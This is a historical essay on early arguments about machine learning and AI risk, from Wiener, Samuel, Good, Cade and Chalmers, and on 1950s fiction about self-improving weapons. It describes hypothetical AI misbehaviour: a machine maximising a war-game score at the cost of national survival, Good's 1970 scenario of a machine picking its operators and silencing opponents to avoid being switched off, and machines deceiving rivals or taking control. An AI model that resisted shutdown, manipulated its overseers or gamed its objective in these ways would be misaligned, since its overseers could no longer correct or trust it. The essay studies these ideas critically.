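Wiener began his article in *Science* by attacking the belief that nothing can come out of a machine which has not been put into it. This is close to the Lovelace objection, though he attributed it to "the man in the street". He argued that "machines can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and may be both effective and dangerous as a result. He gave the example of Samuel's program, writing that players who had faced it saw originality both in its unexpected tactics and in the weights it arrived at. He concluded that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

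Wiener allowed that people might in principle eventually understand everything a machine does. But the machine might finish its task long before they did, and their criticism would then come too late to be useful. He gave the example of a driver whose car may hit a wall before he can react to what he sees and stop.

Wiener also argued that a switch to turn the machine off is not enough, because somebody has to know when to use it. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient has normal strength but cannot stand up because he no longer senses where his limbs are. Similarly, the owner of a bottle factory set to maximum production might already be bankrupt and surrounded by bottles that nobody would buy when he discovered that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

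Wiener thought learning made this worse because the designer would lose track of how the machine reached its conclusions. He distinguished several levels. The simplest game-playing machine follows a fixed policy. A machine like Samuel's revises its policy based on past games, and a more advanced one might revise how it made those revisions. Wiener saw no particular level at which machines would have to stop, though he expected the brain to remain superior at some level for a long time. The statistician I. J. Good would soon argue that the process would accelerate, in what he called an "intelligence explosion", but Wiener did not argue this.

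Turning to war, Wiener thought it "quite in the cards" that learning machines would be used to program the pushing of the button. He also thought that machines that did not learn were "probably already in use" in the field. He offered no evidence for this second claim, and SAGE does not support it, because people committed its weapons.

He made a stronger point when he asked how anyone would train such a machine. Samuel's program could play many games and find out who had won each one. A machine could not get comparable experience of nuclear war, because the world would not survive enough wars. Weapons would also change too quickly for old experience to be much use. The machine would therefore have to learn from war games, as officers already did, and somebody would have to write rules for deciding who had won.

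Wiener thought the greatest danger was that the rules of the game might not match what the country actually wanted. The machine would then probably find a policy that won "a nominal victory on points" but sacrificed everything else, including national survival.

### A war game with the wrong score

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the designers of a war game are interested in missiles, so they award 10 points for each enemy missile base destroyed, deduct 2 for each of their own bases lost, and do not score cities. The machine compares three policies. The last four columns give each policy's total if the designers deduct 0, 5, 10 or 20 points for each of their own cities lost.

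| Policy (all figures invented) | Enemy bases destroyed | Own bases lost | Own cities lost | 0 per city | 5 per city | 10 per city | 20 per city |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Limited strike | 10 | 5 | 8 | 90 | 50 | 10 | −70 |
| All-out strike | 40 | 30 | 50 | 340 | 90 | −160 | −660 |

With no deduction for lost cities, the all-out strike scores highest by a wide margin, even though the country loses 50 cities. The machine has correctly found the policy with the highest score, without changing its goal, and better learning would only make it find that policy more reliably.

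Deducting points for cities doesn't by itself prevent an attack. With a deduction of 5 points per city, the all-out strike still scores highest. At 10 points the limited strike scores highest, and the machine holds fire only when the deduction is larger still. The designers therefore have to decide in advance how many missile bases a city is worth, and the machine will treat their answer as exact.

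Human officers also play war games with bad scoring rules. Unlike the machine in the example, which has only the rules, they know a good deal about what their country wants that the rules leave out. An officer who won by losing 50 cities would therefore presumably notice that something was wrong with the game.

Wiener concluded from cases like this that when a machine acts too quickly or irrevocably for anyone to intervene, we had better be sure we have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

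### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960, in an article he called a refutation. He had written the program Wiener relied on, and he rejected the conclusions Wiener drew from it. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in".

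Samuel argued that any intentions a learning program appeared to have were either the programmer's own, specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions" that followed from them by rules the programmer had also specified. He could imagine a program that changed these rules, or a machine that designed a better machine, but in every case somebody would first have to instruct the machine how to proceed. He thought there was a complete gap between carrying out human wishes, however elaborately, and having a will of one's own, and that anyone who believed otherwise had to believe either in magic or that the human will was an illusion.

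Samuel's technical paper offers considerable support for this. He had supplied all the features on the program's list. He would have liked the program to generate its own, but nobody had found a satisfactory way to make it do so. At any time, an operator could manually change the numbers that determined how far ahead it looked. The program did beat him at checkers, but losing a game to a machine is very different from losing control of it, and Wiener's remark about escaping from "completely effective control" conflated the two.

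The program was also a poor example of a machine that nobody could understand. Its formula had only 16 weights, so Samuel could print it out and see which features mattered. He could not have predicted every move without doing the calculation, but he could find out why one move had scored higher than another.

Samuel hardly disagreed with Wiener about purpose, however. He accepted that people should give a machine the purpose they really want, and compared this to setting a thermostat. Someone who wants the house at 70 degrees in the morning should not set the thermostat to 32. Once he has set it to 70, he can go to sleep without worrying that the furnace will switch to 32 for reasons of its own.

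### How much of Wiener's argument survives

Samuel's reply is very effective against the idea that a learning machine might rebel. The checkers program had nothing like a will, and Wiener invited the criticism by comparing learning machines to genies and clever slaves. In one passage he compared the machine to a Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman, and wrote that the slave "must have dominated the actions of his master". The comparison assumes that the machine has interests of its own, which Wiener had not shown.

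But the war game in Wiener's article needs only a program that is good at maximising a score and a score that leaves out something important, not a machine with a will. Samuel's own experience shows how easily this can arise. He fixed the sign of the term for piece advantage himself, so that the program would favour keeping its pieces and capturing the opponent's. He wrote that if anyone reversed the sign, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose pieces, and further learning would only make it better at that.

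Both men could have cited this as evidence. Samuel could have said that the program's aim depended entirely on the programmer. Wiener could have replied that this was the problem, because the program would pursue a wrong aim as efficiently as a right one, and learning would not correct the aim.

Samuel also described a problem that is harder to notice than a reversed sign. When the program has two kings against one, its position is nearly always a winning one, so every line of play it examines leads to another position with a winning score. The scores don't distinguish a move that finishes the game from one that wastes time, and the program may never win. Samuel dealt with this by slightly reducing the value of a win for each additional move it would take. He said that several of his early attempts at learning had failed because he had not given the program a proper "sense of direction".

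The thermostat comparison leaves out this difficulty. A thermostat has one setting, and the person who sets it knows what 70 degrees feels like. Samuel's first scoring system must also have seemed to describe what he wanted, and he learned what was missing only through failed experiments. Those failures did little harm, because a wasted game of checkers used up only some computer time. Wiener was worried about a machine whose first real test would be a nuclear war.

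Samuel and Wiener also meant different things by what has been "put in". Samuel was right that the program's behaviour followed from its instructions and the games it had played, but this did not mean anybody had foreseen it, as Wiener rightly argued. Learning programs raise the same difficulty for the Lovelace objection.

Wiener's point about time is harder to assess, because checkers provides no evidence for it. The program took about half a minute to move, and its opponent could think for as long as he liked. The argument would apply to a system that acted within minutes and could not reverse its actions, and missile warning was moving in this direction. But somebody would still have to connect the machine to the weapons with no person in between. Samuel could fairly have answered that this was a decision for governments, and that a learning program could not make it for them.

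Wiener had no evidence that anyone was planning to connect a learning machine to weapons. His argument is best read as conditional. If people give such a machine control of weapons, train it on war games and cannot follow what it is doing in time to intervene, a flaw in the scoring rules could be catastrophic. Samuel's reply does not refute this, but it does show that the machine would not create those conditions by itself.

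### Wiener's answer in *God and Golem, Inc.*

Wiener returned to the subject in *God and Golem*, which grew out of lectures at Yale in January 1962 and a seminar in France that summer. This time he directly addressed the objection that a designer builds in all of a machine's unexpected intelligence. Wiener replied that this was true in one sense, but that the designer need not have foreseen all of the machine's new habits. If Samuel had foreseen them, he should have had no trouble beating his program. The passage reads like an answer to the article in *Science*, though Wiener doesn't mention the article there.

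The reply is less conclusive than it looks, because a weak player can understand exactly how a strong program works and still lose to it when the program examines many more positions than he can. Losing shows only that Samuel could not work out the best moves as well as the machine could. He may still have understood what sort of player it would become.

Wiener explained the learning process with his own example. A machine might begin by weighting command of the board, mobility and number of pieces in the ratio 9:4:4, and its record of wins and losses might then lead it to change the ratio to 10:3:2. He said the machine was continually transforming itself "into a different machine". This makes the process sound more like redesign than it was, because only the three weights change, while the rule for changing them stays the same.

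Elsewhere in the book, Wiener argued that a machine could make a working copy of another machine by recording its responses to random electrical noise and setting a collection of standard circuits to respond in the same way. Small copying errors would produce variations that later copies could inherit, so machines might in principle evolve by natural selection. Wiener meant to show that this was possible, and admitted that the parts were expensive and not available ready-made. He did not use this argument in his warning about war.

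Wiener had sharpened his warning. He now argued that a machine set to win a war game would pursue victory even if it meant "the extermination of your own side", unless its programmers had included survival in the definition of victory. He thought they might well leave it out. Nobody had experience of a war in which both sides used atomic weapons, so the rules of the game would rest on conjecture. He also believed that generals, missile companies and others had an interest in the more optimistic conjectures, because a war that destroyed everyone would leave the armed forces without a purpose. The game's scoring would therefore tend to err on the side of optimism.

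Wiener also worried that some people, whom he called "gadget worshipers", admired machines partly because they could blame a machine for a terrible decision. An official could tell himself that he had only followed an objective device he did not fully understand. This gave Wiener a reason to think that people might hand over such decisions without being forced to, something his earlier article had largely assumed.

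Wiener had very little evidence that anyone was using learning machines to choose the moment of attack. He wrote that he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption that the United States and the Soviet Union were "toying with the idea". Since he had long refused military work, he was unlikely to have known either way.

Wiener also considered "failsafe" design as a remedy, in which a device is built to break down harmlessly. A pump, for instance, can be made to empty itself instead of bursting. He thought this was legitimate and useful against a danger that people already understood, but of very little value against one that nobody had recognised. In the war game, a mechanism triggered by faults would also not activate, because the machine is doing what its designers told it to do.

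Wiener himself suggested keeping people in the process. Usually, he wrote, we check our progress towards a goal and turn back if we don't like where we are going. He would not have wanted to ride in the first automatically steered car unless it had a handle he could use to take control. He did not explain how an officer could do the equivalent during a missile attack, when there might be no time to check anything.

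### Myth or threat

Other critics thought Wiener had overestimated the machines. Mortimer Taube, a specialist in information retrieval, published *Computers and Common Sense: The Myth of Thinking Machines* in 1961. He argued that researchers had no sound basis for claiming that machines could think, learn or translate languages, and that much of the field consisted of promises.

Samuel believed that machines could learn, and had written a program to prove it, but he denied that learning made them independent. Taube doubted whether the word "learning" was justified at all. If he was right, nobody would be able to build a learning machine good enough to plan a war. That would not necessarily make anyone safer, because a government that believed claims that machines could learn might give the job to a bad machine.

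Paul Armer, who worked on computing at the RAND Corporation, a research institute closely tied to the Air Force, worried about the effect of such attitudes on research. He wrote *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines* in 1960 to try to improve the climate for work on artificial intelligence. He did not expect to convert everyone who denied that machines could be intelligent, but he asked them to tolerate research into the question. He also thought it a mistake to look for a single line between intelligent and unintelligent machines, since intelligence had many dimensions and a machine could be strong in some and weak in others.

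Armer's approach fits the checkers program rather well, since the program could search thousands of positions but could not invent a new feature of the board to consider. The approach is a weaker answer to Wiener, because a machine can be dangerous in one job without being intelligent in every respect, and more tolerance for research would not help anyone decide which jobs to keep away from it.

Samuel (1962) opened *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for a social science journal, by declaring the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He may have been replying to both Taube and Wiener.

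### Whether IBM had a reason to reassure people

Samuel signed that article from IBM, and his employer's interests may have affected what he wrote. IBM knew that the checkers program was valuable publicity. According to Schaeffer, Samuel demonstrated it on television on 24 February 1956, and IBM's president, Thomas Watson, had it shown to shareholders. Watson correctly predicted that the demonstration would raise IBM's stock price by fifteen points.

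The stock price is evidence that IBM gained from making its computers look clever. IBM plausibly also wanted them to look harmless, since it sold computers to businesses and the Air Force and would hardly have wanted those customers to think of them as genies. But the stock price doesn't establish that, and none of this shows that IBM asked Samuel to answer Wiener or told him what to write. Samuel's position was also consistent with his technical paper, which he had published before Wiener gave the lecture. In it he described the sign of the piece-advantage term as one of the instructions the experimenter uses to define the machine's task.

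Samuel held much the same view long after he left IBM for Stanford University. Commenting on *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, one of Wiener's early papers, Samuel (1981) called it "a level-headed assessment" and approved of its attitude to computers, which he thought showed no great fear of them. He contrasted it with some of Wiener's later work, including the 1960 article. By 1981 computers were taking over many tasks once thought to belong to people. Samuel feared that Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation" would have been much worse if he had foreseen this.

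## I. J. Good's self-improving machine, 1959 to 1970

Samuel accepted that a machine might one day design a better machine, as long as somebody told it how to proceed. The British statistician I. J. Good reasoned that if the better machine could also design machines, it could produce a better one still, and he expected the series to far surpass human intelligence in a short time. In 1965 he called this an "intelligence explosion". His account is probably the fullest from the period of a machine that redesigns itself, as opposed to one that learns a single task or grows by patches. Good was not writing about a defence computer, although he spent much of his career working for defence and intelligence organisations.

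### Von Neumann and Turing

Parts of the idea were about ten years old. In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann discussed automata that build other automata. A lathe is more complicated than the parts it cuts, and von Neumann thought that an automaton below a critical size would likewise be more complicated than anything it built. Above that size, the process could "become explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex than itself. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early writing on the dangers of artificial intelligence, quotes the passage.

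However, a machine might build another that was much more complex but no more intelligent, with many more parts and no greater ability to solve problems. Von Neumann was also describing what could happen if someone arranged the process properly, and he did not say in the passage how fast it would go. If he was right, he had answered one objection to self-improving machines, but he had not shown that machines would improve.

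Alan Turing was more interested in who would end up in charge. In a 1951 paper, he described how intelligent machines might learn and improve, and thought they would not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers". At some stage, he wrote, we should "have to expect the machines to take control". In the lines lukeprog quotes, Turing does not mention a machine that designs its successor.

### Good's work for governments

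Good knew Turing well. During the Second World War he was the main statistician in code-breaking teams that Turing and others led at Bletchley Park, according to *A conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996). After three years at Manchester University, Good went back to secret work. His vita, hosted by Virginia Tech, places him at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, from 1948 to 1959 and at the Admiralty Research Laboratory from 1959 to 1962. He then consulted for two years for the Communications Research Division of the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), an American research organisation that worked for the Defense Department.

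Little of this was visible to his readers. Zabell, who has written about Good's career, suggests that a vita from the early 1970s would have listed the code-breaking only as "Foreign Office". A biographical page from the University of St Andrews reports that in the early 1950s Good called his later secret work at GCHQ pointless but harmless, whereas a discovery in pure mathematics might have helped bad people do harm.

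Good finished the first draft of his best-known paper on intelligent machines, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in April 1963, while he was a consultant at IDA. He thanked a Mrs Euthie Anthony of IDA for typing it. This is not evidence that IDA commissioned the paper or that any defence agency meant to build the machine. The paper was based on talks Good had given at a neuropsychiatric institute in Los Angeles and at an engineers' meeting, and its title page gives the addresses of an Oxford college and a civilian computer laboratory.

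### An explosion with two possible endings, 1959

IBM hired Good for a few weeks in 1958 and 1959, partly to evaluate the perceptron. He lectured at one of its laboratories in December 1958, and IBM printed the text in June 1959 as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959).

Good was not very impressed by Rosenblatt's perceptron. He had heard at second hand that Rosenblatt had replaced his early mathematics with new work and then said that the new work was wrong too. Good listed the name "perceptron" first among Rosenblatt's contributions, because it had brought publicity and a $100,000 grant. But he thought the theorems were worth attempting. He also guessed that an efficient thinking machine would eventually combine an ordinary computer with partly random networks like Rosenblatt's.

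In the same lecture, Good defined learning in a way that allows for several levels. A system learns if experience leads it to make changes that tend to improve its procedure for reaching an aim. Good called the method it uses to make these changes a type II procedure. A system that improves its type II procedure is learning how to learn, and there could be further levels above that. Wiener drew much the same distinction a year later, and Samuel's checkers program learned only at the lowest level.

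Near the end of the lecture, Good imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that could design a better one. He said an "explosion" would then "clearly occur". People would hand over all the problems of science and technology to the machines and would no longer have to work. Good thought the result could be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". Wiener later reached much the same conclusion about purpose by thinking about war games, but Good did not discuss how a designer might get the aim wrong.

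Good also expected very little warning. He thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to a critical size, so people would go quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore argued for more research on simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, to lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He gave no evidence for the critical size, and by his own reasoning the transition would be longer if moderately clever machines turned out to be useful.

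Good estimated that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years to develop, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. The estimate assumed that somebody would succeed within a hundred years, which he considered more likely than not.

### Two oracles and a satellite, 1962

Good developed the idea in his 1962 essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. A note in it cites a page of a statistical journal from 1951, so he may have been thinking about an explosion in science long before the IBM lecture.

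Good began with a version of the Lovelace objection that he often heard at computing conferences, that a computer does only what its program tells it, "except when it goes wrong". He thought this was useful for explaining the machines of the day to beginners but was becoming less convincing. His example was a program that proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by comparing the triangle with itself turned over. Good thought this proof was better than the one its programmers would have found.

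Good then explained how people might build the first machine that could design a better one. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but spent only about a million of them on human forms. He inferred that the main difficulty was building something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. The inference is shaky, since the steps that took evolution longer may not be harder for an engineer. He thought a machine with a baby's intelligence would cost many times more, and one with the intelligence of a baby Newton only a small percentage more than that. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine".

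Good noted that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. He proposed letting such a machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

Good also considered what would happen if the first two machines were American and Russian. He wanted there to be only one machine eventually, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. But he was not very worried about the first two, because he thought they could hold a summit conference by satellite and would "presumably decide to connect themselves together into a single machine". He called this a possible route to world government and added, "Oracles of the world unite!" He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

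The joke suggests that he did not mean the scene as a forecast in every detail. Still, he assumed without argument that linking the two machines would lead them to cooperate. A fast link lets two machines exchange information, but it doesn't give them the same aims. If each government had built its machine to serve its own side, each machine might do better by deceiving the other than by joining it. In the novel *Colossus* (1966), a similar link ends much less happily.

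### The ultraintelligent machine, 1965

By 1965 Good was making a stronger claim. His paper opens with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He defined this as a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

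Later writers often leave out this proviso, although it contains most of what Good said in the paper about safety. It is an odd safeguard because people would be relying on the machine's advice about how to control it, so they would need another way to find out whether it was docile. A machine that wasn't docile could give advice about controlling its successors that sounded just as useful as a docile machine's.

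Good did not expect anyone to build the machine by accident. He estimated that simulating every neuron in a human brain might cost $100 billion, at $10 for each artificial neuron. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion. He thought it "fairly probable" that if somebody could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, doubling the cost would produce an ultraintelligent one.

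Good tried to estimate what the machine would be worth. Someone had put the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at £100,000 million or more, and Good suggested valuing the machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes". He doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of a Keynes to build it. On these figures, the spending would be worthwhile even if the chance of success were only one in a billion. But the calculation leaves out a possible loss on the same scale. Good admitted that the machine's value could be positive or negative, and that the human race might become redundant.

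Good favoured a very large artificial neural network, perhaps with tiny radio transmitters and receivers in place of wires. Tuning a transmitter and receiver to each other more accurately would strengthen the connection between them. People would teach the machine much as they teach a child, by reward and punishment. Good thought they would not need to solve every problem about the meaning of words beforehand, because the network could learn meanings.

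People would build the first ultraintelligent machine on purpose and choose its general design, but even that machine would have abilities that nobody had specified in detail. Its successors would be further from any human plan. Good wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

Good mostly looked forward to the self-improving machine. He thought it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely and might solve the problems caused by "microbes and men", as well as the social problems that machines would create. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

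### When the argument goes through

Good presented the explosion as an immediate consequence of his definition, but it needs several premises:

1. People can build a machine that is better than any person at designing machines.
2. That machine can design a better one, and so can each of its successors.
3. The improvements do not soon become too small to matter.
4. The redesigns are quick enough for many of them to happen in a short time.
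5. Somebody allows and equips the machines to build what they have designed.

The definition gives some support to the second premise, as the philosopher David Chalmers explains in *The Singularity* (2010). If people designed the first machine, and the machine is a better designer than people, it should be able to design something better than itself. The same reasoning then applies to the next machine. But this assumes that a better design always exists and that a somewhat better designer can find it.

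The third premise is independent of the second. Suppose we could measure intelligence on a single scale, and the first machine scored 1,000. If successive machines gained 10 points, 5 points, 2.5 points and so on, each would be better than the last, but none would ever reach 1,020, however long the series continued.

The fourth premise depends on how the time needed changes from one redesign to the next. In the table's three hypothetical cases, the first redesign takes 2 years, and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the same time, or 1.5 times as long.

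| Redesigns completed | Total years if each takes half as long | Total years if each takes the same time | Total years if each takes half as long again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 10 | 26.4 |
| 10 | 3.996 | 20 | 226.7 |

*All figures are invented.*

In the first case the total never reaches 4 years, however many redesigns there are. In general, if the first redesign takes *a* years and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before, the total after *n* redesigns is

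*a* × (1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*), when *r* is not 1.

If *r* is between 0 and 1, *r*ⁿ shrinks towards 0 and the total approaches *a* / (1 − *r*). With *a* = 2 and *r* = ½, this is 4. If *r* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

The redesign times have to shrink fast enough for their total to stay finite. If the redesigns took 2 years, then 1 year, then two-thirds of a year, then half a year, with the *n*th taking 2/*n* years, each would be quicker than the last, but the total would still grow, very slowly, past any number we chose.

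No real series could fit infinitely many redesigns into 4 years, because making and testing parts takes time. If each redesign took at least a month, the halving would stop after five redesigns, just under 4 years from the start. New machines would then appear once a month, which is still very fast. Good did not need an infinite series. In a note to his 1962 essay, he explained that by "explosive" he meant development far faster than any science had ever seen.

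Steady redesigns could also produce growth without an explosion. If each machine were 10 per cent better than the last and each redesign took 2 years, the machine would be about 2.6 times as good as the original after ten redesigns, or 20 years. People would have time to notice and decide whether to continue.

### Chalmers's version and the problem of difficulty

Chalmers divides the argument into three stages. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" is more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" is at least as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse. He argues that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+, so his version can be right even if Good's dates were badly wrong.

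Each of these steps also assumes that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers calls such obstacles "defeaters" and gives disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention as examples. A nuclear war or a government ban on the research could be a defeater, so even a sound version of the argument doesn't show that the explosion is inevitable.

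Chalmers separates the growth of intelligence from the growth of speed. In one of his examples, a machine takes two years to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. The successor does the same amount of thinking in one year, the next machine in six months, and the whole series would fit into four years if there were no physical limits. The intervals halve only because speed doubles. At a constant speed, intelligence would grow by 10 per cent every two years, as in the slower case above.

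A serious objection is that better machines may be harder to design. A designer that is twice as capable will finish in half the time only if the next problem is no harder than the last. If the problem is twice as hard, the redesign takes as long as before. If it is three times as hard, the redesign takes 50% longer, as in the last column of the table, where the tenth machine arrives after more than 200 years. Each machine is still a better designer than the one that built it, so the objection is compatible with nearly everything in Good's paragraph except the assumption that ability must grow faster than difficulty.

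Good was aware of related doubts. His 1962 essay mentions a warning from R. A. Fairthorne that experiments on small artificial networks might be misleading about large ones. Good himself wondered whether a brain with too many neurons would become impossible to organise, as businesses and countries can. An editor's note at the end of the essay adds that some scientific problems might remain slow even for a very good machine. (The example was psychical research.)

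Good answered that human brains may have stopped growing for reasons that would not affect a machine, such as the risk of becoming top-heavy. He thought it more likely than not that machine intelligence had no ceiling. But this does not answer the objection about difficulty, because progress can slow without reaching a ceiling. In the 1960s nobody had a machine that could do any significant part of its own redesign, so there was nothing to measure. Companies have since begun to estimate how much of their AI research their own systems do.

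The word "unquestionably" was therefore too strong. Good had shown that an explosion would follow if design ability kept ahead of the difficulty of the next design. He had reasons to think it might, but no evidence about how the two would compare.

### Why rivals might hand over policy

Samuel could most easily have questioned the remaining premise, that people would let such machines act. In 1966 the British writer C. M. Cade gave a reason to believe it, in a passage that lukeprog reprints. Cade expected that building a machine with superhuman thinking ability would take a major national effort, and that a country that had paid for one would want to use it fully, and so to use it for the main decisions of national policy.

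The country would then have to choose between limiting the information it gave the machine, which would lead to worse decisions, and setting no limits, which would in effect surrender control of the nation to the machine. Cade thought competition would settle the matter, because a nation led by a superior, unemotional intelligence would soon dominate the world. Somebody would therefore build one, if not in the West then in a country "more accustomed to iron dictatorships". Other nations would have to choose between "surrendering national control to mechanical ministers" and being ruled by nations that had already done so. He expected the process to end in a single dictatorship over the whole Earth.

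On Cade's assumptions, countries face an arms race. If a rival keeps its policy in human hands, a country can dominate it by handing its own policy to a machine. If the rival has already done so, the country has to do the same or accept defeat. Handing over is the better choice in both cases, even though both countries might prefer a world in which neither did it. This holds even if the machine does not want power or redesign itself, as long as it is better at policy than ministers are.

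That is a large assumption, and Cade moved too quickly from giving a machine information to giving it control. A government could let the machine see everything and still reject its advice. Rejecting it would be harder if officials could not follow the machine's reasoning and a rival was acting at once on its own machine's advice. Wiener had worried about a similar lack of time. An enforceable agreement between the rivals could also affect whether a government gave its machine control, which is presumably why Good wanted a single machine under the United Nations.

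### Switching it off, 1970

Good discussed the problem of control at more length in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), an article for an environmental journal. Some people had suggested that a person should stay ready to switch the machine off. Wiener had already pointed out that this helps only if the person knows when to do it. Good worried that the machine could influence who that person was.

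In the passage lukeprog quotes, the machine first recommends its own operators, choosing older men who would not be worried about losing their jobs, and suggests paying them well. Later it replaces them with robots. It has its opponents, the new Luddites, ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. The early steps require only that people follow advice that seems sensible at the time. Good concluded that we should watch the "motivation" of machines as carefully as we watch that of politicians.

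Samuel would presumably have asked why a machine should mind being switched off. Good had given part of an answer in 1962, when he wrote that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated, whether or not they feel anything. We can extend this reasoning to switching a machine off. A machine with almost any long-term aim will achieve less of it if someone turns it off, so it could have a reason to prevent that without fearing death. To succeed, it would also need to understand people well enough to manipulate them, which no machine of 1970 could do.

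Good still expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades. He argued that even a small chance of having one soon made it worth discussing, because the effects, "good or bad", would be enormous. He called for an association to study the subject and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. He also mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace", in which computers would help nations cooperate. The phrase reverses "push-button war", and the proposal fits his earlier hope that American and Russian machines would join together.

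Good wrote that if machines replaced people and were not conscious, their society would be pointless, because nobody would be there to take an interest in it. He gave such a world a value of zero, which he thought better than the negative value of the many human societies in which most people had lived in misery.

Few people took up the argument at the time. Chalmers says that the 1965 paper went largely unappreciated, and the historian Paul Ceruzzi remembers the 1970 article chiefly for the first public discussion of Colossus, the secret wartime code-breaking computer at Bletchley Park. The computer should not be confused with the later novel of the same name. Ceruzzi also recalls that Good described future generations of computers, leading to one that would spontaneously announce "Cogito ergo sum", and that Good advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

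Good eventually became much more pessimistic. In 1998 he wrote a short third-person account of his life for a computing award. Barrat, who found it among papers kept by Good's former assistant, quotes from it in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good recalled his opening sentence of 1965 and said he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

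## Fiction about weapons that outgrow their design, 1953 to 1973

Good expected the first self-improving machine to come from a deliberate and very expensive project. Some fiction writers instead imagined armed machines that improved themselves without anyone intending it. Four works from 1953 to 1973 describe the fear more directly than most scientists did. Two are short stories by the American writer Philip K. Dick and the Soviet physicist Anatoly Dneprov about robots that fight on the ground. The other two, by the British novelist D. F. Jones and the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, are about computers that governments build to run their defence.

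A fiction writer has to explain steps that a warning can leave out, such as why anyone gave the machine its weapons and why nobody turned it off, though the resulting story is not evidence that a machine could do what the writer describes.

### Factories that design their own weapons

*Second Variety* (Dick, 1953) is set six years into a war between the Soviet Union and American-led United Nations forces. The Western governments have fled to a base on the Moon. Their side is close to defeat until it introduces "claws", small metal spheres with spinning blades that find people by their body heat. Automatic factories deep underground, behind the Soviet lines, make the claws.

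The first claws are slow, and technicians on the Moon improve the designs. Later models repair themselves. People keep away from the factories because going near them is too dangerous, and nobody worries much about this while the claws seem to be winning the war. Two American soldiers excuse the weapon by saying that the Russians would have invented it if the Americans hadn't. Their reasoning is similar to Cade's 1966 argument that competition would force nations to hand policy to machines.

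The factories then start designing new types by themselves. Russian soldiers have learned to shoot anything that looks like a machine, so the new types look like people. One is a wounded soldier who begs to be let into a bunker, and another is a small boy with a teddy bear. American soldiers wear a tab whose radiation disables the claws, but the new types are lined with lead, so the tab doesn't affect them.

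The makers planned a robot that kills living people, a factory with no staff and a tab to protect their own troops, but not the disguises or the lead shielding. The claws outgrow their design through redesign, while their aim stays the same. That aim never included an exception for Americans. The tab only switched the claws off, so it was an obstacle to killing, and a better claw would get past it. Wiener's war game has the same kind of gap, because its scoring rules leave out something the designers cared about.

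The claws get better, but nothing in the story suggests that the factories get better at designing them, so this is still not Good's intelligence explosion. Dick also never explains how the factories identify which designs work. They would need reports from the battlefield and a way to connect a success to the feature that caused it. Without these, they could produce new types indefinitely without improving on the old ones.

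The story is more convincing about how far people's knowledge lags behind the machines. The soldiers have found metal plates numbered I and III, so they know there must be a second variety. When a soldier called Klaus is shot and bursts into gears and wheels, Major Hendricks, the main character, assumes Klaus was the second variety. He lets the other survivor, a young woman called Tasso, take the only ship to the Moon and gives her the signal that will guide her to the base. Then he finds that the plate inside Klaus is marked IV, and realises that Tasso is the second variety when he sees several identical copies of her walking towards him.

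Tasso had used a bomb against the other robots. Hendricks realises at the end that her variety designed it for that purpose, and that the machines have begun making weapons to use against each other. The varieties come from different factories and apparently communicate very little. If the fighting went on, the factories whose products survived would presumably shape the next generation, so competition would partly determine the machines' design.

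### Weapons bred by selection

In Dneprov's "Crabs on the Island", an engineer named Cookling goes to a tropical island to run what Larque Press (2018) calls a "Darwinian experiment" with metal crabs that copy themselves. He hopes that competition among them will produce a weapon. When his companion demands to know where a second crab came from, Cookling replies, "It was born! It was born during the night!"

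Sokol (2023), writing on a personal blog, dates the Russian original to 1958 and finds it reminiscent of "Second Variety". The stories are alike, and Hendricks even compares a claw to a "hideous metal crab". But there is no evidence that Dneprov had read the American story, and either writer could have got the idea from von Neumann's work on automata that build other automata.

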